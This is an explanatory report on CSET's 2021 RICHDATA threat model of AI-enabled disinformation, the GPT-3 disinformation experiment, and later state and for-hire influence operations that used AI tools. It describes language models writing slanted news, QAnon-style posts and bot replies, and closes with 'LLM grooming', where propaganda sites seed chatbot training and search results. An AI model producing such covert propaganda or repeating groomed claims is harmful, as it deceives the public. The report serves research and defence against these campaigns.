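# Katerina Sedova's Threat Model of AI-Enabled Disinformation (CSET, 2021)

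## What is the paper, and what was known about AI and disinformation when it appeared?

*AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns, Part 2: A Threat Model* is a December 2021 policy paper on how artificial intelligence could strengthen organized deception online. Katerina Sedova wrote it with Christine McNeill, Aurora Johnson, Aditi Joshi and Ido Wulkan at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that studies new technologies and national security. The website OODA Loop reported its release on 20 December in *CSET Releases Part II of Series* (2021), having covered Part 1 earlier that month.

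In Part 1 of CSET's *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns*, the team focuses on how human operators run a campaign, which they compare to digital marketing with malicious intent. The operators study an audience, set up believable personas, post a steady flow of content, amplify it, and argue with the users who respond. The team named this sequence RICHDATA. In Part 2, the team examines where in the sequence machine learning (software that learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules) would help the operators. At *More than Deepfakes*, a later CSET event on the two papers, the organizers summed up the expected gains as speed, volume, reach and more precise tailoring of messages.

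Before working on disinformation, Sedova spent thirteen years at Microsoft, where, according to TechCongress' biography, she led a team of engineers who tested critical layers of Internet Explorer, including its networking and security features. She earned a master's degree in foreign service at Georgetown and co-authored a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence on Russian state-sponsored actors, their tactics and the weaknesses of social media platforms. She then advised Senator Maggie Hassan as a fellow on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. After CSET, she joined the State Department. According to the Atlantic Council, where she is now a nonresident senior fellow, she coordinated efforts against Russian information manipulation and served at the US embassy in Kyiv during the war. Her software experience probably influenced the paper,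 since threat models and kill chains are common tools in computer security.

### The terms

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, define an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience. (Sedova co-authored this follow-up before she entered government.) Under their definition, the message can be true. In 2016, for instance, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, used fake Facebook personas to organize a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic center in Houston. Such a scheme doesn't need to make false claims about the world, because it deceives people about who is organizing it. The CSET team uses the narrower term "disinformation campaign" for influence operations that covertly and intentionally spread false or misleading information.

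A threat model is a structured account of who might attack, by what steps, and where defenders could stop them. A kill chain, a term from the military and cybersecurity, describes an attack as a sequence of stages. The attacker has to complete every stage, so defenders can choose the one that is easiest to break. Goldstein and colleagues later described a short kill chain for machine-written propaganda, in which someone must build a capable model, the propagandist must get access to it, the output must reach people, and it must affect what they believe.

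A language model is a machine-learning system that learns patterns from a very large body of text and can continue whatever text a user gives it. A deepfake is a realistic image, audio clip or video made or altered with machine learning. A social bot is a software-run social media account that poses as a person. Most research on disinformation had focused on fake images and video, and in 2023 Goldstein and colleagues still considered text underexplored by comparison.

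### The GPT-3 experiment

Much of what people knew about machine-written disinformation in 2021 came from Sedova's own colleagues. In May of that year, Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Sedova published CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, which tested whether GPT-3, then the leading language model, could write for a disinformation campaign. OpenAI had introduced GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. Only vetted researchers could use it, and the CSET team had free access. The Russian interference campaign of 2016 had relied on hundreds of people, and the team wanted to know how much of such a staff's writing a machine could do.

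They set GPT-3 six tasks:

| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | How it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrative reiteration | Varied short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excelled with little human involvement |
| Narrative elaboration | A medium-length story from a prompt such as a headline | Did well, and consistently so after extra training |
| Narrative manipulation | A news article with a new slant | Did reasonably well with little oversight, in a small study |
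| Narrative seeding | New material for a conspiracy theory | Copied the style easily; the effect on followers is unknown |
| Narrative wedging | Divisive messages for members of a particular group | Produced credible messages in minutes, with human help |
| Narrative persuasion | Messages to change people's views, some tailored to their politics | Shifted survey answers, with human help |

Length explains a good part of the pattern. Errors accumulate as a machine-written text gets longer, so GPT-3 was much better at tweets than articles. For the elaboration task, the researchers gave GPT-3 headlines from the *New York Times*, the *Epoch Times* and the *Global Times* and asked for articles in each outlet's style. It matched the *New York Times* style only 52% of the time, though Lohn cautioned in an interview that the judge was a classifier CSET had built itself. The researchers then trained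 the older GPT-2 further on a small set of examples, which took about half an hour, and the results improved markedly. GPT-2 was already public, so restricting access to GPT-3 did nothing to stop anyone else from doing the same.

In the rewriting task, GPT-3 had to retell five Associated Press stories in a strongly favorable or unfavorable way. One story reported that Donald Trump had not asked his backers to disperse after they stormed the Capitol. In GPT-3's version, Trump was "rightfully disappointed" and wanted his supporters to be peaceful. The rewrites scored lower for authenticity than the originals, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2021), so this example deserves limited weight. GPT-3 did better with QAnon, a conspiracy theory that spread through cryptic posts signed "Q". Given a few samples, it produced new posts in the same style, and one named Huma Abedin, an aide to Hillary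 Clinton, although the prompt had not included her name.

For most of this work, the researchers relied on what they called a human-machine team, in which a person writes a prompt, keeps the good output and adjusts the prompt. Musser said at a panel that fast feedback loops of this kind gave the best results, according to Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021). The panel also discussed a machine-written article on a 2020 protest in Washington that referred to "Mayor Trump". Once a human editor had vetted the article for such mistakes, most of the team's CSET colleagues had difficulty telling whether a person or a machine had written it. The researchers did not think any existing system could replace the whole Internet Research Agency, according to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021).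 They pictured a few senior managers instructing a machine and choosing among its outputs, whereas earlier campaigns had needed teams of writers.

### Did the messages change minds?

Of the six tasks, only the persuasion task measured an effect on readers' opinions. GPT-3 wrote short statements for and against two policies, withdrawing US troops from Afghanistan and sanctioning China, and the researchers chose which to show to American survey respondents. Dunhill (2021), in *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*, reports a sample of 1,171 people, while Infosecurity Magazine reports about 1,700. Respondents found the statements at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, and 70% of the time when a statement matched their own view.

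In the headline result, the share of people who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages against sanctions, according to the CSET team's summary. Breaking Defense reported a smaller effect from the same researchers, with readers 50% more likely than a control group to oppose sanctions. The two figures can't describe the same comparison, and they may differ because opponents were counted differently. Both are relative changes, and a doubling from a low base can involve few people.

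There are other reasons for caution. Musser stressed that nobody knew how long the effects lasted. People answering a survey also read more attentively than people scrolling through a feed. Comparing respondents who saw GPT-3's messages with a control group shows whether the messages worked, but not whether a paid human propagandist would have done better. A later preregistered experiment, which Stanford HAI (2024) summarized in a policy brief, made that comparison. US respondents found GPT-3's articles nearly as persuasive as real articles from covert foreign campaigns on the same six topics.

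The CSET team considered its own results a low-end estimate, because a government with more money and fewer scruples could push such a system further. The Next Web's *GPT-3's ability to 'write disinformation' is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) called the research strong but the coverage hyperbolic. It argued that GPT-3's articles were useless for fooling anyone, that its tweets needed heavy curation, and that troll farms already had cheaper ways to find talking points. It is fair to say that GPT-3 could not work on its own, and the researchers had conceded this. But the claim about curation fits badly with their finding that short repetitive messages took little human effort. Musser's reply on troll farms, given at the Black Hat security conference that August, was a reasonable guess that the arguments might not need to be good if an operator could produce them in bulk.

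At the same conference, Lohn and Musser estimated in *Disinformation at Scale* what it would cost to produce disinformation in bulk with GPT-3. They put the processors for one running copy of the model at about $50 an hour and its speed at 50 milliseconds per token (a word or piece of a word), so a 30-token message takes 1.5 seconds and costs about two cents. To supply 1% of the traffic on a platform with 850 million messages a day, an operator would need 8.5 million messages daily, which would take about 150 copies of the model and cost $65 million a year. Lohn thought such costs were prohibitive for individual hackers but not a major obstacle for a powerful state. The operator would also need about 350,000 fake accounts, each posting 24 messages a day. The researchers advised defenders to look for these accounts, because they saw very little hope of detecting the bots from the text of their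 messages.

All of this evidence is about a model from 2020, and systems have improved greatly since then. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that frontier models were more persuasive in text conversations than elite debaters who had researched the issues in advance and were competing for cash prizes.

### The main claim

In May 2021 the GPT-3 team called a future of automated disinformation plausible but not inevitable. In December Sedova and her coauthors went further, writing in the summary of Part 2 that the use of AI in disinformation campaigns was "not only plausible but already underway" and that a future of AI-powered campaigns was "likely inevitable".

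The first of these statements covers AI in general, including the use of personal data to target individuals and the tools behind deepfakes. There was little evidence that language models had actually been used for disinformation. Three months earlier, when a reporter asked whether anyone had used them this way outside the laboratory, Musser answered that it would not surprise him but that there was no good way to know. For text, the team could show only that the capability existed and was spreading. Sedova had warned that developers were already releasing clones of GPT-3, and that comparable models existed in Chinese, Russian, Korean and French.

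The second statement is conditional. The CSET authors wrote that an AI-powered future "might not be altogether disruptive if societies act now", and said that the responsibility to act falls on governments, technology platforms, AI researchers, the media and the people who read the messages.

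## How did the authors expect AI to change each stage of a campaign?

The RICHDATA kill chain divides a disinformation campaign into seven stages: reconnaissance, infrastructure, content creation, deployment, amplification, trolling and actualization. Sedova's team drew them as a pyramid, according to the Information Professionals Association's *CSET Study Unveils “RICHDATA” Disinformation Kill Chain*. Lockheed Martin had earlier used a kill chain to analyze intrusions into computer networks, and in 2019 Schneier proposed one for information operations. *IO Factory* (2026), a simulation of AI-enabled influence campaigns, cites both works.

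The attackers in the model are state and non-state actors who want to shape public opinion, sow chaos or erode trust. The authors name no countries in the summaries of the two papers, but a 2022 CSET article that draws on Sedova's report singles out Russia and China. Domestic groups belong in the model too, since the authors call disinformation an instrument of "domestic political warfare" as well as of competition between states.

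### The Internet Research Agency before AI

Employees of the Internet Research Agency did by hand much of what Sedova and her coauthors expect machines to do. The agency was a private enterprise, according to the University of New South Wales case study *Understanding Mass Influence* (2023). Hettena, in *The Origins of the Internet Research Agency*, reproduces a job advertisement from August 2013 for "internet operators" in St. Petersburg to comment on websites, write blogs and social media posts, and document their work with screenshots. The pay was 1,180 rubles for an eight-hour shift, or 25,960 rubles a month (about $790 at the time), plus free food. The shifts overlapped so that someone was at work from eight in the morning until ten at night.

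Russia's operations first targeted its own citizens and neighbors, then expanded to the United States in 2014, according to New Knowledge's *The Disinformation Report* (2018). The campaign targeting Americans produced 10.4 million tweets and more than 1,000 YouTube videos. It reached 126 million people on Facebook and over 20 million users on Instagram.

### Reconnaissance and infrastructure

In reconnaissance, operators study where their audience talks and what its members care about. A person can do this by reading forums, but only for a few groups at a time. The authors expected machine learning to help by exploiting personal data, such as the records people leave online of what they read, like and share. An algorithm can search millions of these records for patterns that a human analyst would miss. It might find that users who follow certain pages tend to react to posts about one local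 grievance. An operator can then show those users such a post and show their neighbors something else.

In the summary of Part 2, the CSET team describes the online environment, in the present tense, as "ideally suited" to targeting individuals precisely. This was probably the least speculative of the forecasts, because advertisers were already doing it. The main gain is personalization. Operators also gain some speed, because they can use what marketers call social listening (software that tracks online discussion) to pick up a topic while it is still trending.

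Next, operators need accounts, personas and groups to carry their messages, and these take time to build. *TROLLMAGNIFIER* (2021), a study of state-sponsored trolls on Reddit, describes accounts that post unrelated material for a while to attract followers. Operators also reuse accounts. Some Russian trolls who had spread disinformation about Crimea later changed identity and moved on to American politics. The Internet Research Agency tried several visual identities for its Black Matters Facebook page, from a plain logo to a gothic typeface, according to Hack Liberty's copy of DISARM, a catalog of disinformation techniques.

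Machine learning can supply the faces for such personas. In a generative adversarial network, one program produces images and a second, trained on real photographs, classifies them as real or fake. The first program keeps adjusting so that more of its images pass as real, which makes its faces more realistic. Investigators can't trace a generated face back to a real owner, as they might with a stolen profile photo.

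The tools behind deepfakes can also impersonate a real person by copying their face or voice. The authors considered this already possible in 2021, but few people had used it in politics. According to the 2022 CSET article, political deepfakes were largely absent from the 2020 US presidential election, and simple editing and misleading captions were still far more common. Operators have little reason to make a deepfake when a false caption gets the same result.

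### Content and deployment

A campaign needs a constant supply of posts, articles, photos, memes and videos, and the 2013 advertisement describes the work of producing them. The authors wrote that language models and deepfake tools could already manufacture "viral disinformation at scale". The GPT-3 experiment supports the claim about scale, but it did not test whether posts go viral, which depends on the people who see them.

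Lohn and Musser estimated that GPT-3 would cost two cents per message, so 10.4 million tweets would cost roughly $200,000. That sum would have paid about 22 people for a year at the advertised wage, while the campaign employed hundreds of people and lasted for years. The comparison somewhat overstates the savings, because the employees did much more than write tweets and someone would have had to check GPT-3's output. Still, a language model could take over the writing more easily than any other part of the agency's work.

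Goldstein and colleagues later argued that language models might also improve the text, because propagandists who know little of their target's language or culture could get more credible messages from a model than they could write themselves. Models could also make campaigns harder to discover. Investigators often find a campaign because its accounts copy and paste the same text, and a model can word every message differently.

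In the deployment stage, operators release this material onto the internet. They plant tailored posts and take over legitimate online forums, using fake personas, botnets, coordinated groups of people and paid advertising. The summary of Part 2 contains no separate forecast for this stage, but AI would probably help operators test their messages. Ben Buchanan, who worked on the GPT-3 study, told Axios that operators could try many variants of a message and see which ones caught on. A troll farm can do this too, but it has to pay human writers for each variant, including the ones that fail. Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to make such tests cheaper to run across several platforms.

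### Amplification and trolling

Once the material is online, operators try to spread it with bots, platform algorithms and social engineering (manipulating people into helping). Platforms use machine learning to decide which posts to show, and they tend to favor posts that get reactions. If an operator's fake accounts react to a post, the algorithm may show it to more real users. Operators need no AI of their own for this, and campaigns were doing it long before GPT-3.

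Operators can also use machine learning to run the bots. A bot that reposts the same link every few minutes is easy to spot, but according to the 2022 CSET article, newer techniques produce bots that are better at imitating human behavior and avoiding detection. Bot-detection services contribute to the problem by publishing their training data, which bot builders can use to learn what distinguishes bots from people.

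Fake accounts can only start the spread of disinformation. The Reddit trolls in *TROLLMAGNIFIER* staged discussions among themselves, and real users replied to or shared the posts without knowing who was behind them. In Part 1, the CSET team warns that a campaign with a large enough organic following can become indistinguishable from a society's authentic discourse. By then, removing the original bots may do little to stop it.

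In this model, trolling means sustained engagement with real users, which the authors compare to "hand-to-hand combat". It is slow because one employee can only argue with a few people at a time. It was also important to the Internet Research Agency. *Engaging with others* analyzed the agency's English-language Twitter operation from 2015 to 2017 and found that its contact with outsiders went through three phases. This contact was key to introducing new troll accounts to the network's audience.

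The authors' most forward-looking case concerns this stage. They wrote that language models and deepfake tools, paired with human operators, "may soon" allow social bots to mimic human behavior online and troll people with precisely tailored messages. As the 2022 article outlines it, operators would combine chatbots with social listening, prepare a pool of messages that a person has checked, and deliver a personalized version to each audience. If a user replied, the chatbot could respond to what they had said.

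The article also predicted that fully autonomous bots would soon appear in large numbers and improve with experience. Sedova and her coauthors were more cautious and expected a person to stay involved, which fits what they knew about GPT-3's mistakes. Goldstein and colleagues later classed one-on-one chatbots as a new tactic rather than an existing one that AI would make cheaper. That seems right, because the agency could have hired more writers with a bigger budget, but no troll farm could assign a writer to every voter.

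### Actualization

In the last stage, the campaign changes people's minds or moves them to act. The Houston protests are the best-known example of moving people to act, but the agency asked for many other things. The DISARM entry hosted by Hack Liberty lists advertisements for writers at BlackMattersUS, an invitation to apply for a reality TV show, and requests for lawyers to volunteer on immigration cases. Such requests are useful partly because the operator knows the message worked if a lawyer volunteers or a crowd turns up, whereas a change of opinion is hard to observe from St. Petersburg.

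A language model could write these advertisements and answer the people who respond to them. But the summary of Part 2 lists no technique specific to actualization. AI contributes to this stage only through the earlier ones, by finding more receptive people and giving them more convincing messages.

### Three trends that could make matters worse

The authors list three trends that could increase these risks, one of which is the blurring line between foreign and domestic operations. *The State(s) of Foreign Information Operations* (Sikora and Schafer, 2025) describes Russia, China and Iran as exploiting people's trust in local sources and increasingly using domestic actors to launder foreign material. Meanwhile, domestic groups have adopted the methods of foreign ones. Language models add to the confusion because they write fluent English, and awkward English used to be one clue that an American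 persona was fake.

The blurring of foreign and domestic activity matters because much policy depends on the distinction. Governments can treat a foreign operation as a security threat, but a citizen who repeats the same claims is taking part in politics. A covert domestic network can mislead voters as badly as a foreign one, and the Carnegie Endowment (2021) questioned whether foreignness alone was a helpful criterion for drawing such lines.

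The second trend is influence as a service, in which governments, parties and other clients pay private companies to run operations. Some sellers charge a monthly fee for access to fake accounts, and others take a share of what the client gains. The client needs no technical staff and can deny involvement if investigators expose the campaign. Goldstein and colleagues expected hired firms to become more important as they automated their writing, and expected lower prices to attract new customers. AI could therefore increase the number of campaigns even if existing propagandists didn't change theirs.

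The third is the conflict over where harmful disinformation ends and protected speech begins. A platform can remove a network of fake accounts for deceiving people about who runs them, without ruling on whether their posts are true. Removal is harder when bots behave like people and word each post differently, because the platform has less evidence of coordination and may have to judge the content. According to the 2022 CSET article, recognizing false claims is a separate problem from recognizing synthetic media, and much harder to automate. Automated systems sometimes block lawful and accurate posts by mistake.

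The team also listed the dual-use nature of platform features in Part 1, and OODA Loop included it in its account of Part 2. Ad targeting, for example, helps retailers and troll farms in much the same way.

### Do cheaper campaigns change more minds?

The stage-by-stage account is convincing about the costs of a campaign but less so about its effects, partly because of the kill chain model. A hacker who has broken into a network can usually finish the job by copying the files. But a propagandist who has completed the first six stages still needs other people to believe the message or act on it, so a campaign can distribute its content and still fail.

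A Russian operation called Secondary Infektion, which ran in parallel to the Internet Research Agency, seems to have failed in this way. In *Exposing Secondary Infektion*, Nimmo, François and colleagues traced its forgeries and fake accounts across six years and 300 sites and platforms. The operators posted on more and more platforms over time, but according to *The Techniques*, part of the same investigation, this did not typically bring more engagement. If distribution wasn't what held the operation back, automating it would not have helped much. The agency's reach of 126 million people on Facebook has a similar limitation as evidence, since it measures exposure and not how many people changed their minds.

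This objection has two good replies. First, when messages take little effort to produce, an operator can try many and keep what works, so a low success rate matters less than it did when people wrote every post. This reply is fairly strong, at least for operators who can measure their results. Second, persuasion may not be the goal. The authors worry about a lasting loss of trust, which a campaign could cause without convincing anyone of a particular claim. This may be true, but it is difficult to test because many other things also reduce trust.

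RICHDATA has no separate stage for measuring results. *Toward interoperable representation and sharing of disinformation incidents in cyber threat intelligence* (2025) explains that DISARM has four phases (plan, prepare, execute and assess), and that operators evaluate the campaign's performance in the last one. Assessment could be one of the most valuable places to apply machine learning. Goldstein and colleagues raised the possibility that propagandists would train a model further on data about which posts users engaged with. Each campaign would then improve the next, which RICHDATA does not show well because its sequence ends with actualization.

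A kill chain for a single type of threat can also leave out what happens alongside it. New Knowledge describes the agency's campaign as one of three forms of Russian interference in 2016, together with attempts to hack voting systems and the theft and leaking of Democratic emails by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) designed a broader kill chain to cover mixed operations like the GRU's, which combined hacking and leaking with social media activity and articles by fake journalists. RICHDATA describes the agency's work well, but an analyst who used only RICHDATA would overlook much of what the GRU did.

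The forecast about costs has been easier to check than the forecast about effects. Hybrid CoE's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026) reports that influence networks linked to China and Russia have used AI tools since at least 2022, and lists greater cost-efficiency among the benefits.

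## Have state actors and hired firms used AI as the model predicted?

State agencies and private firms have largely used AI as Sedova's team expected. Since 2022, they have used it to invent personas, write articles, run bots and talk to real people. This has almost certainly made them more productive. There is far less evidence that they have changed what anyone believes, and most of the known campaigns have had hardly any real audience.

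### The Russian bot farm and the GoLaxy documents

One of the best-documented cases began months after the CSET paper appeared. According to the Justice Department, a deputy editor-in-chief at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, led the development of software that could create fictitious people on social media and post as them. The developers began buying infrastructure in April 2022. In early 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a private intelligence organization with the Kremlin's approval and money, and its members had access to the software. In July 2024 US authorities announced that they had seized two internet domains and searched 968 accounts on X (formerly Twitter), including one for a fictitious Minneapolis resident named "Ricardo Abbott".

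*A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes how the Meliorator software built its personas. A freely available tool supplied photos and short biographies, and a web crawler helped the developers make some of the personas look more authentic. The developers also planned to expand beyond X. CSIS concluded that AI had helped Russia lie more believably, but neither CSIS nor the Justice Department says how many people saw or believed the posts. Three of the four posts that the Justice Department describes were videos of Vladimir Putin, which could have been made without AI. In this case AI mainly helped with the infrastructure stage, by making fake personas easier to create.

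A Chinese company may have used AI for reconnaissance, as the threat model predicted. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a technology company closely aligned with the Chinese government. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, the documents indicate that GoLaxy mined social media profiles and used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to create personas that adapt their messages to each audience. GoLaxy allegedly used these personas before Taiwan's 2024 election and against opponents of Hong Kong's national security law. It had also compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress.

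GoLaxy denies the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) wrote in *Cheap Tricks*, a study for the network analysis firm Graphika, that they had not yet seen compelling evidence of such a campaign. Hybrid CoE more readily accepts the documents as evidence that China has already used the technology on Taiwan and Hong Kong. The cautious reading seems better, since a company's internal papers may describe what it hopes to sell rather than what it has already done.

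### Influence for hire

Sedova and her coauthors expected more private firms to sell influence operations, and that forecast has held up well. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an unnamed commercial operator that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The operator used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write replies and to decide whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. These accounts resemble the social bots that the CSET team thought "may soon" be possible. They engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their posts went viral, but that is a poor test of whether the service worked, because the operator wanted steady contact.

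Banning such an operator doesn't necessarily stop it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation that Anthropic exposed that year to an actor whose ChatGPT accounts OpenAI had shut down in 2024.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine more influence operations and names some of the firms selling them. LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, ran about 70 fake local news sites and attributed the articles to invented journalists. It rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences, which suggests that the political position depended on the customer. Anthropic could not identify the customers, though many articles supported the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo in its conflict with Rwanda.

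BBS Bilisim, a technology company in Istanbul, sold a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. It combined census data with millions of voter records to find the most sensitive issues in each of the country's 222 constituencies. It also managed about 1,000 fake accounts, which behaved like ordinary users for a while before joining a campaign. This one product covered most of the RICHDATA model, from studying the audience to amplifying the posts. On a smaller scale, a Kenyan marketer used the same method to produce batches of 50 tweets praising the energy minister and to advertise retail brands.

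The closest match to the forecast about trolling came from an opposition movement in exile. Operators linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran had Claude process about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style, and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators had also sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history. CSET's model predicted that messages would be tailored to profiles like these, but it focuses on campaigns to sway the public, and this one could also endanger the people it profiled.

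### What did the operators gain?

The volume of output in these cases is hard to explain without AI, although none of them includes a controlled comparison of staff with and without it. LKM's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages through a single Claude account. In Bangladesh, one person wrote a program that requested 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. About 100 runs would account for the 1,500 headlines and 300 stories that Anthropic found. At Russian state media, individual employees used Claude for translation and editing, and Anthropic judged that they produced far more than they could have alone.

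Some of the gains from AI are in office work, which falls outside the model's seven stages. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to draft contracts that required radio staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia. The operator also used it to score the employees' articles and recommend whom to dismiss. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that Russian operatives elsewhere used ChatGPT to update their bosses.

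Hybrid CoE finds that Russian and Chinese operators have benefited from AI in somewhat different ways. Russia lacks the hardware and money to compete in AI development, so its operators rely on tools anyone can buy, which they use for familiar tactics. Chinese operators also use foreign tools, for instance to write long anti-American articles in Spanish that they placed in mainstream Latin American outlets, but China's own AI industry lets them monitor and target individuals too. Operators in both countries have so far used AI to supplement older methods.

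The output has often been poor. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that operators mostly used AI to publish more, whereas Goldstein and colleagues had expected language models to make propaganda more credible and harder to discover. CopyCop, a Russian network that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, sometimes left its instructions to the AI in the published articles. A Chinese network disguised stories from the state broadcaster CGTN as independent news but illustrated some with pictures that still carried the CGTN logo.

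Better writing would not have hidden the links between LKM's sites, which shared a hosting setup and, on one day in September 2025, published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. This supports Lohn and Musser's advice to look beyond the text.

### How many people saw the campaigns?

AI companies rate the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. In Category 1, a campaign stays within one community on one platform. In Category 6, it provokes a policy response or some other concrete action, such as violence. None of the first five operations that OpenAI disclosed scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*.

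The main cases since 2022 compare as follows, with two from October 2026 that OpenAI called Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines:

| Operation | Who ran it | What AI did | Scale | Measured reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RT bot farm | Russian state media and FSB | Created personas and helped run them | 968 X accounts | No published figures |
| GoLaxy | Chinese company | Profiled people and tailored messages, according to leaked documents | Profiles of at least 117 members of Congress | No confirmed campaign |
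| Unnamed service (2025) | Commercial operator | Wrote replies and chose what each bot did | Over 100 accounts | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts |
| LKM Company | French advertising agency | Wrote and rewrote articles | 8,913 articles | Category 2 |
| BBS Bilisim | Turkish technology company | Built the targeting and bot software | About 1,000 accounts | Category 2 |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, posts and contracts | Daily broadcasts | Category 4 |
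| Dark Clark | Russian operators | Forged documents and wrote internal reports | A fake research center with real staff | Category 5 |
| Bogus Bylines | Iranian operation, possibly for hire | Helped pitch articles by invented journalists | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | Category 4 |

The ratings depend heavily on judgment. OpenAI first put a Russian operation called Stop News in Category 3, mainly because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and others later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. OpenAI (2025) then counted about 255,000 views across 50 videos on the operation's YouTube channel, but found no sign that anyone had shared the videos or that the media had cited them.

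View counts can also be misleading. Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels with AI voiceovers, had 120 million views, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found little sign of a real audience because some videos had no comments and others had comments that were probably fake.

Dark Clark did better than earlier campaigns. Its operators ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, under the invented persona Mia Clark, and used it to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released a fake audio clip in which a water company employee said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence*. The campaign got its high rating because of such denials and fact-checks, which show that a rumor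 had become too prominent to ignore but don't show how many people believed it.

AI was probably not the main reason for this success. Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that local researchers, apparently unaware that they were working for Russians, produced much of what the center published. The other two operations in Category 4 also relied on existing audiences, one through a radio station and the other through established news outlets. The Iranian articles still often drew few comments. Across its own cases, Anthropic found that content had the widest real reach when state media distributed it. Operators still struggle to find readers, which fits the earlier doubt about the kill chain.

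The most capable campaigns may be missing from this evidence, because crude ones are easier to catch. AI companies partly correct for that, since they can observe operators before anything goes online, and most of the campaigns they found also drew little attention. But they can't see anyone who runs an open model on their own computers. The companies also have their own interests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes Chinese accounts that blamed data centers for higher electricity prices, a complaint that many Americans make sincerely and that OpenAI would like to rebut. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) does acknowledge that the concerns already existed and that the campaign did not appear to have shifted public opinion.

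### Can AI-written messages change minds?

AI-written propaganda can persuade readers in experiments. Stanford HAI summarized a preregistered study of GPT-3 with 8,221 US respondents. About 24% of those who had read no article agreed with a propaganda claim, compared with 47% of those who had read a real propaganda article and 44% of those who had read GPT-3's version.

A larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had nearly 77,000 British participants discuss political issues with 19 language models. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, though roughly 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate. In a follow-up a month after some of the conversations, more than a third of the effect remained, which partly answers Musser's question about how long such effects last.

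The study offers only weak support for one of the CSET team's assumptions, that a machine could persuade someone mainly by knowing their personal details. Tailoring arguments to the individual made them only slightly more persuasive, while training a model for persuasion and prompting it to include a lot of information helped much more. Precise targeting may still help an operator find the right people or choose which topic to raise with them.

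A live campaign would probably achieve much less than these numbers suggest. Paid participants give a message more attention than people scrolling through a feed. Voters also hear from friends, journalists and the other side, and may discount what a stranger tells them. The survey measured agreement right after reading, when people may just be repeating what they have learned about an obscure topic. LKM had a more basic problem, since almost nobody read its articles. The one-on-one conversations in the Iranian exile campaign are closer to the laboratory setting, so such operations deserve more concern than another network of fake news sites.

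### Propaganda for chatbots

"LLM grooming", a tactic that the summary of Part 2 does not mention, could get around the shortage of human readers. Propagandists publish large amounts of material so that language models will be trained on it or cite it when they search the web. A chatbot could then repeat their claims to someone who would never have visited the original site.

The usual example is the Pravda network, a set of more than 200 Russian websites that together publish thousands of articles a day. Hybrid CoE reports that the sites target countries around the world, some in languages such as Irish and Welsh, which have less competing material online. The articles have little appeal to human readers, which is one reason to suspect that the operators meant them for machines. Chatbots, Wikipedia articles and user-written notes on X have all cited the network.

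NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 with 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about 33% of the time. This figure may overstate how often ordinary users would encounter the claims, because a third of the prompts imitated someone trying to produce disinformation.

Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, found much lower rates in four chatbots. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed. The researchers attribute these references to data voids, which are topics that reputable outlets have covered so little that a search turns up propaganda instead. This would explain why chatbots refer to such sites when answering obscure questions, even if nobody has groomed them.

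The two audits used different questions, so their results, 33% and 5%, don't establish how often real users encounter such claims. The citations also don't show that the network has altered any model's training. A chatbot that searches the web can cite a page published that morning. A company can fix this by excluding the site from searches, but material absorbed in training would be harder to remove.

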